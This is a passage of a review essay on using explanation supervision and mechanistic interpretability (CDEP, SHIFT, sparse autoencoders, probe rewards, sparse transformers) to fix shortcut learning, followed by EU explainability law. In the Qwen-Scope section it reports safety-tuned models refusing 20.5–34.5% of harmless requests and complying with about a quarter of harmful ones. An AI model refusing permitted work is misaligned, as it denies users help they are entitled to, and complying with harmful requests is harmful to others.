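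The gains were larger on artificial shortcuts. When each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in testing, an ordinary network was right 0.2% of the time and CDEP raised this to 31.0%. The penalty from Ross and colleagues left it at 0.2%. CDEP did better because it was used to penalise the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to greyscale would have solved the problem. In film reviews where "he" and "she" indicated the rating, CDEP raised accuracy on sentences with those words from 64.2% to 78.0%.

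Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, tested a related method without planting any shortcut in the data. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object in photographs where people had outlined the objects. On every fifth pass through the data, a program made a heat map of each image. If the map's strongest point fell outside the object, the program blocked the network's internal activity for the surroundings. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one on new photographs (62.0% compared with 61.9%). On six unfamiliar kinds of picture, including paintings and sketches, its accuracy was 2.56% higher in relative terms, which is like going from 50% to 51.3%.

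Zunino and colleagues warn against applying the method on every pass, because the network would ignore context altogether and become less accurate. Context is often a legitimate clue. For example, a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a horse. Marking everything outside the object as irrelevant doesn't distinguish useful context from spurious correlations.

### Better generalisation without better heat maps

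In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found little sign in real images that networks generalise better when their heat maps move to the right part of the image. They had expected to confirm this link, which should exist if explanation supervision works by making a network rely on that part.

Viviano and colleagues built two tasks from public chest X-rays. In one, a network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two centres. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one centre, and in testing 90% came from the other, so relying on the centre led to wrong answers. They marked the edges of the images as irrelevant, because networks trained on such data often rely on the patient's shoulder. In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the X-rays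 had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. For this task, they marked everything as irrelevant except the boxes showing signs of pneumonia.

They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the marks. Two of these, the penalty from Ross and colleagues and GradMask, penalise the derivative of the network's output with respect to the marked pixels. GradMask uses the difference between the two class scores as that output. The other three methods don't compute an explanation of the network's output. The simplest trains the network on copies of the images in which a program has shuffled the marked pixels. ActDiff gives the network both the original and the shuffled copy, and penalises any difference in its internal activity. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two versions apart from that activity, and trains the first network to make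 them indistinguishable.

Viviano and colleagues measured how much each heat map overlapped with the unmarked region, dividing the area the two share by the area that either covers. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with heat maps based on derivatives.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
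| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the heat maps, but shuffled copies gave the highest AUC even though the overlap fell slightly. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from far below chance to 0.68, although its heat maps were a little worse than the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best heat maps on that task but did no better than guessing. Across all the runs, AUC and overlap rose together only on artificial images with a planted shortcut in one corner, not on the X-rays.

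Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one part of the image. A scanner's texture or contrast affects the lungs as well as the background, so a network trained to use only the lungs can still learn it there and then respond to it elsewhere. Zech and colleagues' hospital detector fits this account, since it could identify the hospital with near certainty from most regions of an X-ray. Alternatively, the network may have come to rely on the right region without the heat maps showing it, a failure that Adebayo and colleagues' tests of such maps give reason to expect. In either case, an improved heat map is poor evidence that a developer has fixed the model.

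The results also raise doubts about how much the explanations contribute. The highest AUC on each task came from a method that used people's marks showing which parts of an image matter, but computed no explanations. The marks were useful, but the network could learn from them through altered images at least as well as through a penalty on its explanations.

The marks can hurt performance when there is no shift. With balanced data, ActDiff reduced AUC from the ordinary network's 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task, and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia. The two derivative penalties left AUC almost unchanged, so they were safer but also less useful. Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images, an advantage most developers lack. They caution that they studied only small medical datasets with large shifts.

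### What the marks can miss

People can only mark a spurious feature they know about. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily teach right ones. A pneumonia network that can no longer use the printed label might switch to the scanner's contrast, which nobody has marked. The paper also argues that removing a known spurious feature from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising its use. The skin cancer results partly support this, since dropping the images with patches did almost as well as CDEP.

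Removal isn't always practical. Dropping those images removed about half of the harmless lesions from Rieger and colleagues' dataset, and a hospital with little data might not be able to spare that many. Ross and colleagues add that people's marks may be imprecise, and that a penalty, unlike deleting the feature, lets the model keep using a wrongly marked feature if it is useful enough.

If nobody knows which feature is spurious, Ross and colleagues suggest exploring the Rashomon set by training several models in turn. The program marks the features on which the first model relies most, trains a second model to avoid them, and continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the models, and must still be able to recognise a bad reason. On the digits with grey squares, the second model recovered normal accuracy, but later models began to use the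 squares again. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable.

Another option is to mark the features that should matter and penalise all the others. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analyse a linear version of this idea in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* Experts supply a list of valid concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model, and a pre-trained network supplies further features, some valid and some spurious. Training penalises the weights on everything the experts did not list.

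Suppose a valid feature that the experts did not list is perfectly correlated with a shortcut, and the two features' weights need to sum to 2. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights is 2 however training divides the weight between them, so all of it may go to the shortcut. A penalty on squared weights shrinks the shortcut's weight, but also the valid feature's. Hong and colleagues conclude that some penalties can strengthen a shortcut, and others can suppress real causes that the experts forgot.

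Pixel marks are of little use when the spurious feature has no location, such as a colour cast. Dreyer and colleagues addressed this with RR-ClArC, which replaces the marked pixels with a direction in the network's internal activity. A program finds the direction by comparing images that have the spurious feature with images of the same class that lack it. The penalty is then

$$\left( \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v \right)^2$$

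where $a$ is the internal activity, $f(a)$ is the output computed from it and $v$ is the direction. It grows when a small step along $v$ would change the output. If $v$ is wrong, the penalty may suppress valid information instead. It also can't help with features that people don't know exist, and *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that networks may use features that humans cannot notice.

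A network can also satisfy a derivative penalty while depending on the marked feature. In the pneumonia example, the label is either present or absent. If the output is flat near both values and changes steeply between them, the derivative is close to zero for every training patient, yet removing the label would reverse the diagnosis. The simple model in the example can't do this without becoming very confident, but a neural network has many more ways to do it. Changing the label and checking whether the predictions change would reveal the problem.

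### Training without human marks

Outlining the relevant region in thousands of images is expensive, so some researchers replace the outlines with a signal that a program can compute. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) proposes ALIGN, which trains one network to produce masks and another to classify the images, while also training the classifier to make its heat maps resemble the masks. The paper reports higher accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. Its theoretical analysis links better masks to lower error under a shift, so poor masks can mislead the classifier.

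*Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) requires explanations to be stable across data sources, without using masks. The training program blends two images of the same kind of animal from different places, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other. It penalises the network if the heat map of the blended image differs from the same blend of the two original heat maps. Heat maps that covered every pixel evenly would pass this test trivially, so a second penalty encourages maps that highlight only a few pixels.

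Their main test used Terra Incognita, a set of about 11,000 photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations. They tested on each location in turn after training on the other three. Average accuracy rose from 46.1% with ordinary training to 53.0%. The gain ranged from 0.2 points at one location to 14.3 at another. On a second collection, which combines four sets of photographs, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5%. The figures for ordinary training come from an earlier benchmark by other researchers, so differences in procedure could explain part of the gain.

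Li and colleagues also removed each penalty in turn, testing on one of the four sets of photographs. Ordinary training scored 74.6% and the full method 80.2%. The network scored 78.1% with only the stability penalty and 71.2% with only the other penalty, so the stability penalty accounted for most of the improvement.

This is the largest gain on natural images among these studies, but it is weak evidence about human understanding, because nobody approves or even looks at the reasons. A stable reason can also be wrong. For example, the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs would pass the test if it appeared in every hospital's images.

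Like Viviano and colleagues' results, the comparison shows no general link between good explanations and good generalisation. Li and colleagues scored heat maps by how quickly a network's confidence rose as they revealed pixels in the order the map ranked them. On Terra Incognita, the heat maps from an earlier method of training on explanations scored 0.298, about half the 0.584 for ordinary training, yet the method was slightly more accurate at the new locations (47.8% compared with 46.1%).

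### Reweighting groups instead

Developers can also discourage shortcuts without using explanations. They sort the training examples into groups by class and spurious feature, such as healthy patients with the ward label and healthy patients without it. Group DRO then gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes a network that has already learned the shortcut and retrains only its last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

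These methods need much of the same knowledge as explanation supervision. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that group labels specify which spurious correlations the model should avoid. Group labels take less work than masks, since each image needs one label instead of an outline, and they work for features without a location. But the methods need examples of the rare groups. If only ten healthy patients have the ward label, DFR can retrain on at most 40 images across the four groups. Group DRO can fail because a large network may memorise those ten.

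On Terra Incognita, Group DRO scored 43.2%, below ordinary training. But its groups were camera locations, and it should work best when groups are defined by known spurious features.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared the two approaches under conditions closer to those in a hospital. The image datasets were small, and the shortcut almost always predicted the class in both the training and validation data. The methods that use explanations, including RR-ClArC, generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent.

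CFKD starts with an image and changes it as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the image really belongs to the new class. The teacher can be a human expert or, in experiments, a model known to be unbiased. Suppose a classifier of smiling faces relies on a watermark that is usually bolder on images of smiling faces. CFKD may change the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" just by making the watermark bolder. The teacher judges that the face still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The training data then contain more unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, which makes the watermark a less useful clue.

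CFKD creates the missing cases, so it can work even if the shortcut predicts the class perfectly in the original data, where the group methods have no such cases to reweight. It also needs no group labels or masks. It is harder to use with many classes because the program has to produce altered images for each possible change of answer.

This study is the strongest recent evidence that explanations can help improve generalisation, with three reservations. First, Bender helped develop CFKD. Second, the study applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training. Third, CFKD uses explanations to create new training images, so its success does not show that penalising a network's reasons works.

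Delzer and Bender found practical problems with most of the methods. The validation data had so few examples of the rare groups that Delzer and Bender could not reliably choose settings or decide which version of a model was best. All the methods except CFKD needed group labels. They tried to produce these automatically with SpRAy, a tool that sorts heat maps into clusters so that a person can label a whole cluster at once, but it worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. They also note that in earlier benchmarks, ordinary training sometimes did as well as the specialised methods.

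### Written explanations and language models

For text, people can write their reasons in sentences instead of marking features. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the language model T5-Base on human explanations for two tasks: answering common-sense questions and judging whether one sentence implies another. In some versions, the model learned to write an explanation alongside its answer. In others, one model wrote explanations and a second used them to choose an answer.

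No version changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The largest changes were drops of 2.1 points on the questions and 0.5 points on the sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues took this as evidence that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but also that models struggled to learn from human explanations.

One reason may be that the explanations often revealed the answer. A second model could work out the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of the questions and 97% of the sentence pairs. An explanation such as "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" mostly restates the answer "exhaustion", so it may teach the model little beyond the label. T5-Base is also very small by current standards, and larger models may learn more from the same explanations.

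## Whether understanding a large network's internals improves its training

Explanation supervision is hard to apply when the unwanted influence is an idea. In a written biography, for example, dozens of ordinary words may hint at a person's gender, and few people could mark them all. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, try to find the idea inside the network and act on it there. If they succeed, developers could correct what a network learns without making the whole network readable.

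### How researchers find features and circuits

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*).

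A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these patterns. It converts the activations $x$ into a much longer list $h$, then rebuilds $x$ from $h$ as closely as it can:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding $x$. The second penalises activity in $h$, so that most of its entries are zero for any one input. Researchers call each entry a feature, which in this section means something inside the network rather than a column in a table. Alibaba's Qwen team released a set of these autoencoders with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). For an 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders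 turn 4,096 activations into about 65,000 features and allow only 50 or 100 to be active at once.

People or another language model label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. The label is a guess, so researchers test it by changing the network's activity and watching the output. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate this kind of change in a network that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced one early module's output with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed. The same swap worked in any of the first three blocks, so activity there is enough to determine the answer.

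A circuit is a set of features or other components, with the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters. To continue "The athlete that the managers like" correctly, the model has to rate "does" as more likely than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. Marks, Rager and colleagues found features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others that mark the end of the clause about the managers. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on such sentences, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

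Deleting every feature in turn to measure its effect would take too long, so researchers estimate all the effects from derivatives. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as a classifier's loss, and $a$ is a feature's activity, then

$$m(\text{feature deleted}) - m \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

For a feature with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the estimated change is −0.6. The derivative may change as the activity falls to zero, so Marks and colleagues averaged it over ten points along the way.

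### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues then used these methods to repair a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

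They found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most in The Pile, a large collection of general text. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. They call this method SHIFT. Zeroing features can disrupt useful information, so in one version they retrained the classifier on the original training biographies.

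| Method | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Right about profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Deleting 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

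The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. SHIFT with retraining came close to this rate, and was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, which a developer with this problem would not have. The autoencoders were essential. When Marks and colleagues tried the same method with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

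It also mattered that they interpreted the features on general text. In the training biographies, a feature that was active for every nurse would also be active for every woman, so it was impossible to tell from them which of the two it represented. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem in an imaginary translation model whose training data contain only male doctors, where a neuron might stand for "doctor" or for "male". General text includes male nurses and female professors, so such features can be told apart.

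This is good evidence that people can improve a network's performance on unfamiliar data by reading its internals, without collecting new labelled examples. But the case was easy in some ways, because the researchers had introduced the fault themselves and gender is as easy to recognise as the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' photographs. They also didn't compare their method with simpler repairs, such as deleting names and pronouns from the biographies.

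The most demanding step is training the autoencoders, which takes a lot of computation for a large model, though developers need to do it only once per model. Someone must then interpret the features. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in activations, and an unwanted signal could remain in that part. Cirillo and colleagues similarly warn that an autoencoder may not contain a feature for the concept a developer wants to remove.

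### Suppressing a concept during fine-tuning

Multilingual language models sometimes slip into the wrong language in the middle of an answer. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to correct this fault. They found that a feature for Chinese became more active just before a model switched to Chinese. Subtracting this feature from the activations made the switch less common, while subtracting a feature for English had little effect, so the Chinese feature seemed to help cause the fault.

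Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the activity of an unwanted language feature $s$, measured before ReLU removes negative values, and $\alpha$ is its average level in text in the language the model should be using. Suppose a Chinese feature averages −2 in English text. If it rises to 1, the penalty is 3. A threshold of zero would give a penalty of only 1, and would not penalise a rise from −2 to −0.5. In tests on two models, a zero threshold usually worked less well.

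Deng and colleagues fine-tuned five openly released models and counted the answers that contained characters from the wrong language. They compared their method with a simpler penalty that lowers the probability of words in that language and needs no autoencoder. The table shows how often each model switched to Chinese after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Word penalty | Feature penalty |
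|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74% | 0.67% | 0.42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78% | 0.96% | 0.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16% | 0.42% | 0.28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |

The feature penalty cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 combinations of model, language and training set. It beat the word penalty in all 30, sometimes narrowly, and in 28 it also beat a method that rewards the model for staying in one language. Effects on other abilities were small and mixed. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.1 points and Qwen3-8B lost 2.1.

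These results show that knowledge of a network's internals can make a correction more effective. However, the fault was already rare, and a typical improvement affected about four answers in a thousand. The fault was also visible in the output, so the autoencoder helped to remove it but was not needed to discover it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, another technique from 2025, removes the activity pattern for an unwanted concept from the network throughout fine-tuning, to stop the model from relying on that concept as it learns. Deng and colleagues' method only penalises the pattern. Both methods require someone to identify the concept first.

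### Choosing examples and rewards from internal activity

Developers can also use internal features to choose training examples. The Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The team listed the features that seemed relevant to safety and identified those that no example in an initial set activated. It then had a language model write new prompts from the descriptions of those features, and kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature.

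A model trained on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 of these targeted synthetic ones handled 77.75% of test prompts correctly. It scored 71.75% with 8,000 real examples, and 72.00% when half of the examples were synthetic but not aimed at particular features. With 120,000 real examples it scored 78.75%, so choosing examples by feature gave nearly the same result with one-fifteenth of the data.

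But the score averages results on harmful and harmless requests, and the targeted examples improved only the results on harmless ones. The new model wrongly refused 20.5% of harmless requests, compared with 34.5% for the model trained on 8,000 real examples, but it complied with 24% of harmful requests, up from 22%. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the real training examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model would handle very different requests.

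*Qwen-Scope* also applies features to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Models occasionally get stuck repeating the same text, but too rarely to provide many bad examples for training. The Qwen team increased the activity of features linked to repetition to make the model repeat itself, then trained it to avoid doing so.

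Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and computed the reward itself from internal activity. Their team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to reduce false claims in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly released Google model. A stronger model with web search can check each claim, but doing this throughout training is expensive. Instead, the team used it to label a set of claims, then trained small classifiers called probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. During reinforcement learning, one probe flagged doubtful claims. Gemma had to keep, retract or correct each one, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections.

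The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself, 13 came from corrections that resolved a false claim, and 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Even without reinforcement learning, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims when it had the probes and inserted its own corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model during use, and less from changing what it had learned.

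Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 using the stronger model. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it had not become more accurate just by saying less. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by a point or less, but its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. However, the same stronger model supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so any mistakes it tends to make could affect both the training and the evaluation. Optimising a model against an interpretability measure can make the measure less informative, so Prasad and colleagues computed the training rewards from a frozen copy of the original model.

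These experiments are more relevant to practice than the repair of a classifier built on Pythia-70M, because Gemma, Llama and Qwen models are widely used. However, they are research demonstrations on copies of released models, and do not show that a company has improved a product by training it this way.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

Developers would know better what to change if they could tell from a network's internals how it would behave on data outside its training set. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correct. It could check that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or that they were properly nested. The string "(())" passes both tests, while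 "())(" passes only the first. The training strings passed both or neither, so either rule gave perfect results on them.

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then gave them strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Sixty-six models accepted every one, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule implies. Another 18 used a cruder rule, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have given too many wrong answers. A model's behaviour on familiar data therefore does not always indicate how it will handle unfamiliar data.

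The researchers looked for clues in attention heads, which control how much each position in the string contributes to later steps. In some models, a head distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones so far, which a model must detect to follow the nesting rule. The researchers identified these heads using only familiar strings. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head, so its absence was much less informative.

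A model's basic settings, such as its number of layers, were often a better predictor than its internals of whether it followed the nesting rule. On models that Li and colleagues had held back, the settings gave an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the presence of a head. The internals were more useful for a combination of settings that was missing from the earlier models, where the heads scored 0.73 and the settings alone scored 0.54, close to guessing.

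Knowing which heads predicted a behaviour was also a poor guide to changing it. Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of head then followed the nesting rule more often, even though having that head had predicted following the rule, so strengthening such a head to encourage the rule might have the opposite effect. About a quarter of the heads of this type also reversed their preference on unfamiliar strings. Removing the patterns could greatly change accuracy on unfamiliar strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average, so a developer who tested the change only on familiar data would have missed most of its effect.

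In 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions, a particular kind of attention head also predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, but removing it made almost no difference.

In both experiments, a developer could have found out which rule a model followed by testing it on the unfamiliar examples. Looking inside the model would be more valuable when nobody knows which test examples to write. But Li and colleagues chose tasks with known rules and trained many models on them, and they acknowledge that useful patterns would be harder to identify in realistic settings.

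### Training language models to have readable circuits

If circuits are hard to find in an ordinary network, developers could train a network whose circuits are simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. During training they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

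They compared these models with ordinary ones that predicted code equally well, on 20 simple tasks such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The smallest circuit that could do a task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. For the quotation marks, 12 components and 9 connections were enough. One neuron detected the opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the string.

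Understanding a circuit let Gao and colleagues predict mistakes on inputs they had not yet tried. One sparse model decided whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. For example, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens would average 0.2, while a flat list of the same length with one would average 0.1. If the nested list grew to 40 tokens, its average would fall to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat one. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, so studying a simple network had revealed a weakness in networks that are much harder to interpret.

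This supports Rudin's claim that people find faults by following a model's computation, in this case a fault on an unfamiliar kind of input. Gao and colleagues used the weakness to test their understanding of the circuit and did not retrain the model to remove it, so the result does not show that finding the fault leads to a better model. Interpreting each of their three circuits by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they had picked ones that looked simple.

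For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller and easier to read but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Requiring language models to have such readable circuits would currently rule out any competitive model. On tabular data, by comparison, choosing a GAM usually lowers accuracy by a few points.

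They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark.

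### When simpler methods do as well

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave research on them a lower priority. That year, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler ones that used the activations directly. Li and colleagues cite both findings among the signs that interpretations often fail to carry over to new data.

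One reason is that the features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also report that changing a feature's activity can work as intended on some inputs but have no effect, or an unwanted one, on others. A developer who suppresses a feature during training therefore needs to test the result on several kinds of data.

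When developers know which concept matters and have labelled examples of it, a probe may be all they need. Prasad and colleagues computed their rewards with such probes and used no autoencoder. An autoencoder has a clearer advantage when nobody has labelled the unwanted concept, because people can read through its features and may recognise something they had not thought to look for. SHIFT was designed for that situation, but its main test used a fault the researchers chose in advance.

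## What legal and organisational requirements lead developers to do

The researchers in these experiments chose to look inside their models, but many developers will do so only if it helps their business or if a law, regulator or employer requires it. A requirement can improve a model only if it changes how developers build the model, for example by leading them to use a simpler one, drop a doubtful feature or test on data from elsewhere. A company may be able to comply by just attaching an explanation to a model it would have built anyway.

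None of the main rules in the European Union and the United States requires an interpretable model. They ask for explanations, documentation or testing.

| Rule | What it asks for | Kind of demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, and information about their logic | Explanation | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Outputs that users can interpret, with instructions | Mainly documentation | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
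| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for people affected by a decision | Explanation | In force on paper since August 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons for refusing credit | Explanation | In force |
| US guidance on banks' models | Testing, monitoring and independent review | Testing and documentation | In effect since April 2026, but not binding |

### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract or those the person has explicitly agreed to. Because the article covers only fully automated decisions, a bank can comply by giving an employee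 a real part in each decision, whatever kind of model the employee consults.

The demand for an explanation comes mainly from Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers have disagreed about how much that covers. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc reports that an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took the phrase to include both the method behind a score and the reasons for a particular result. In 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. It held that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but that handing over a complex formula would not. A company can compute the first kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, for any opaque model.

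The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the whole package in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February and then negotiate with the member states (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The present Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

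The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text from July 2026, requires developers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank.

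Interpreting an output can require much less than understanding how it was computed. A doctor who knows that seven in ten patients with a score of 0.7 fell ill can interpret that score without knowing how the network produced it. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, goes further and calls for designs that let deployers understand how a system works. But recitals only guide how courts read the articles and don't create duties of their own.

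Article 13 also requires instructions for use, which are more relevant to generalisation. The instructions must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and the system's performance on particular groups of people. If a company has to describe how its pneumonia classifier's accuracy changes with another make of scanner, it has a reason to test the classifier on that scanner. The test could reveal a shortcut even if nobody looks inside the network. By contrast, the instructions need to cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

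These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026 because delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

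The European Commission's *Article 86* lets someone whom a decision seriously harms ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses in Annex III. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date it takes effect, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones Article 13 but not Article 86. However, the timetable also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

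### American rules for lenders and banks

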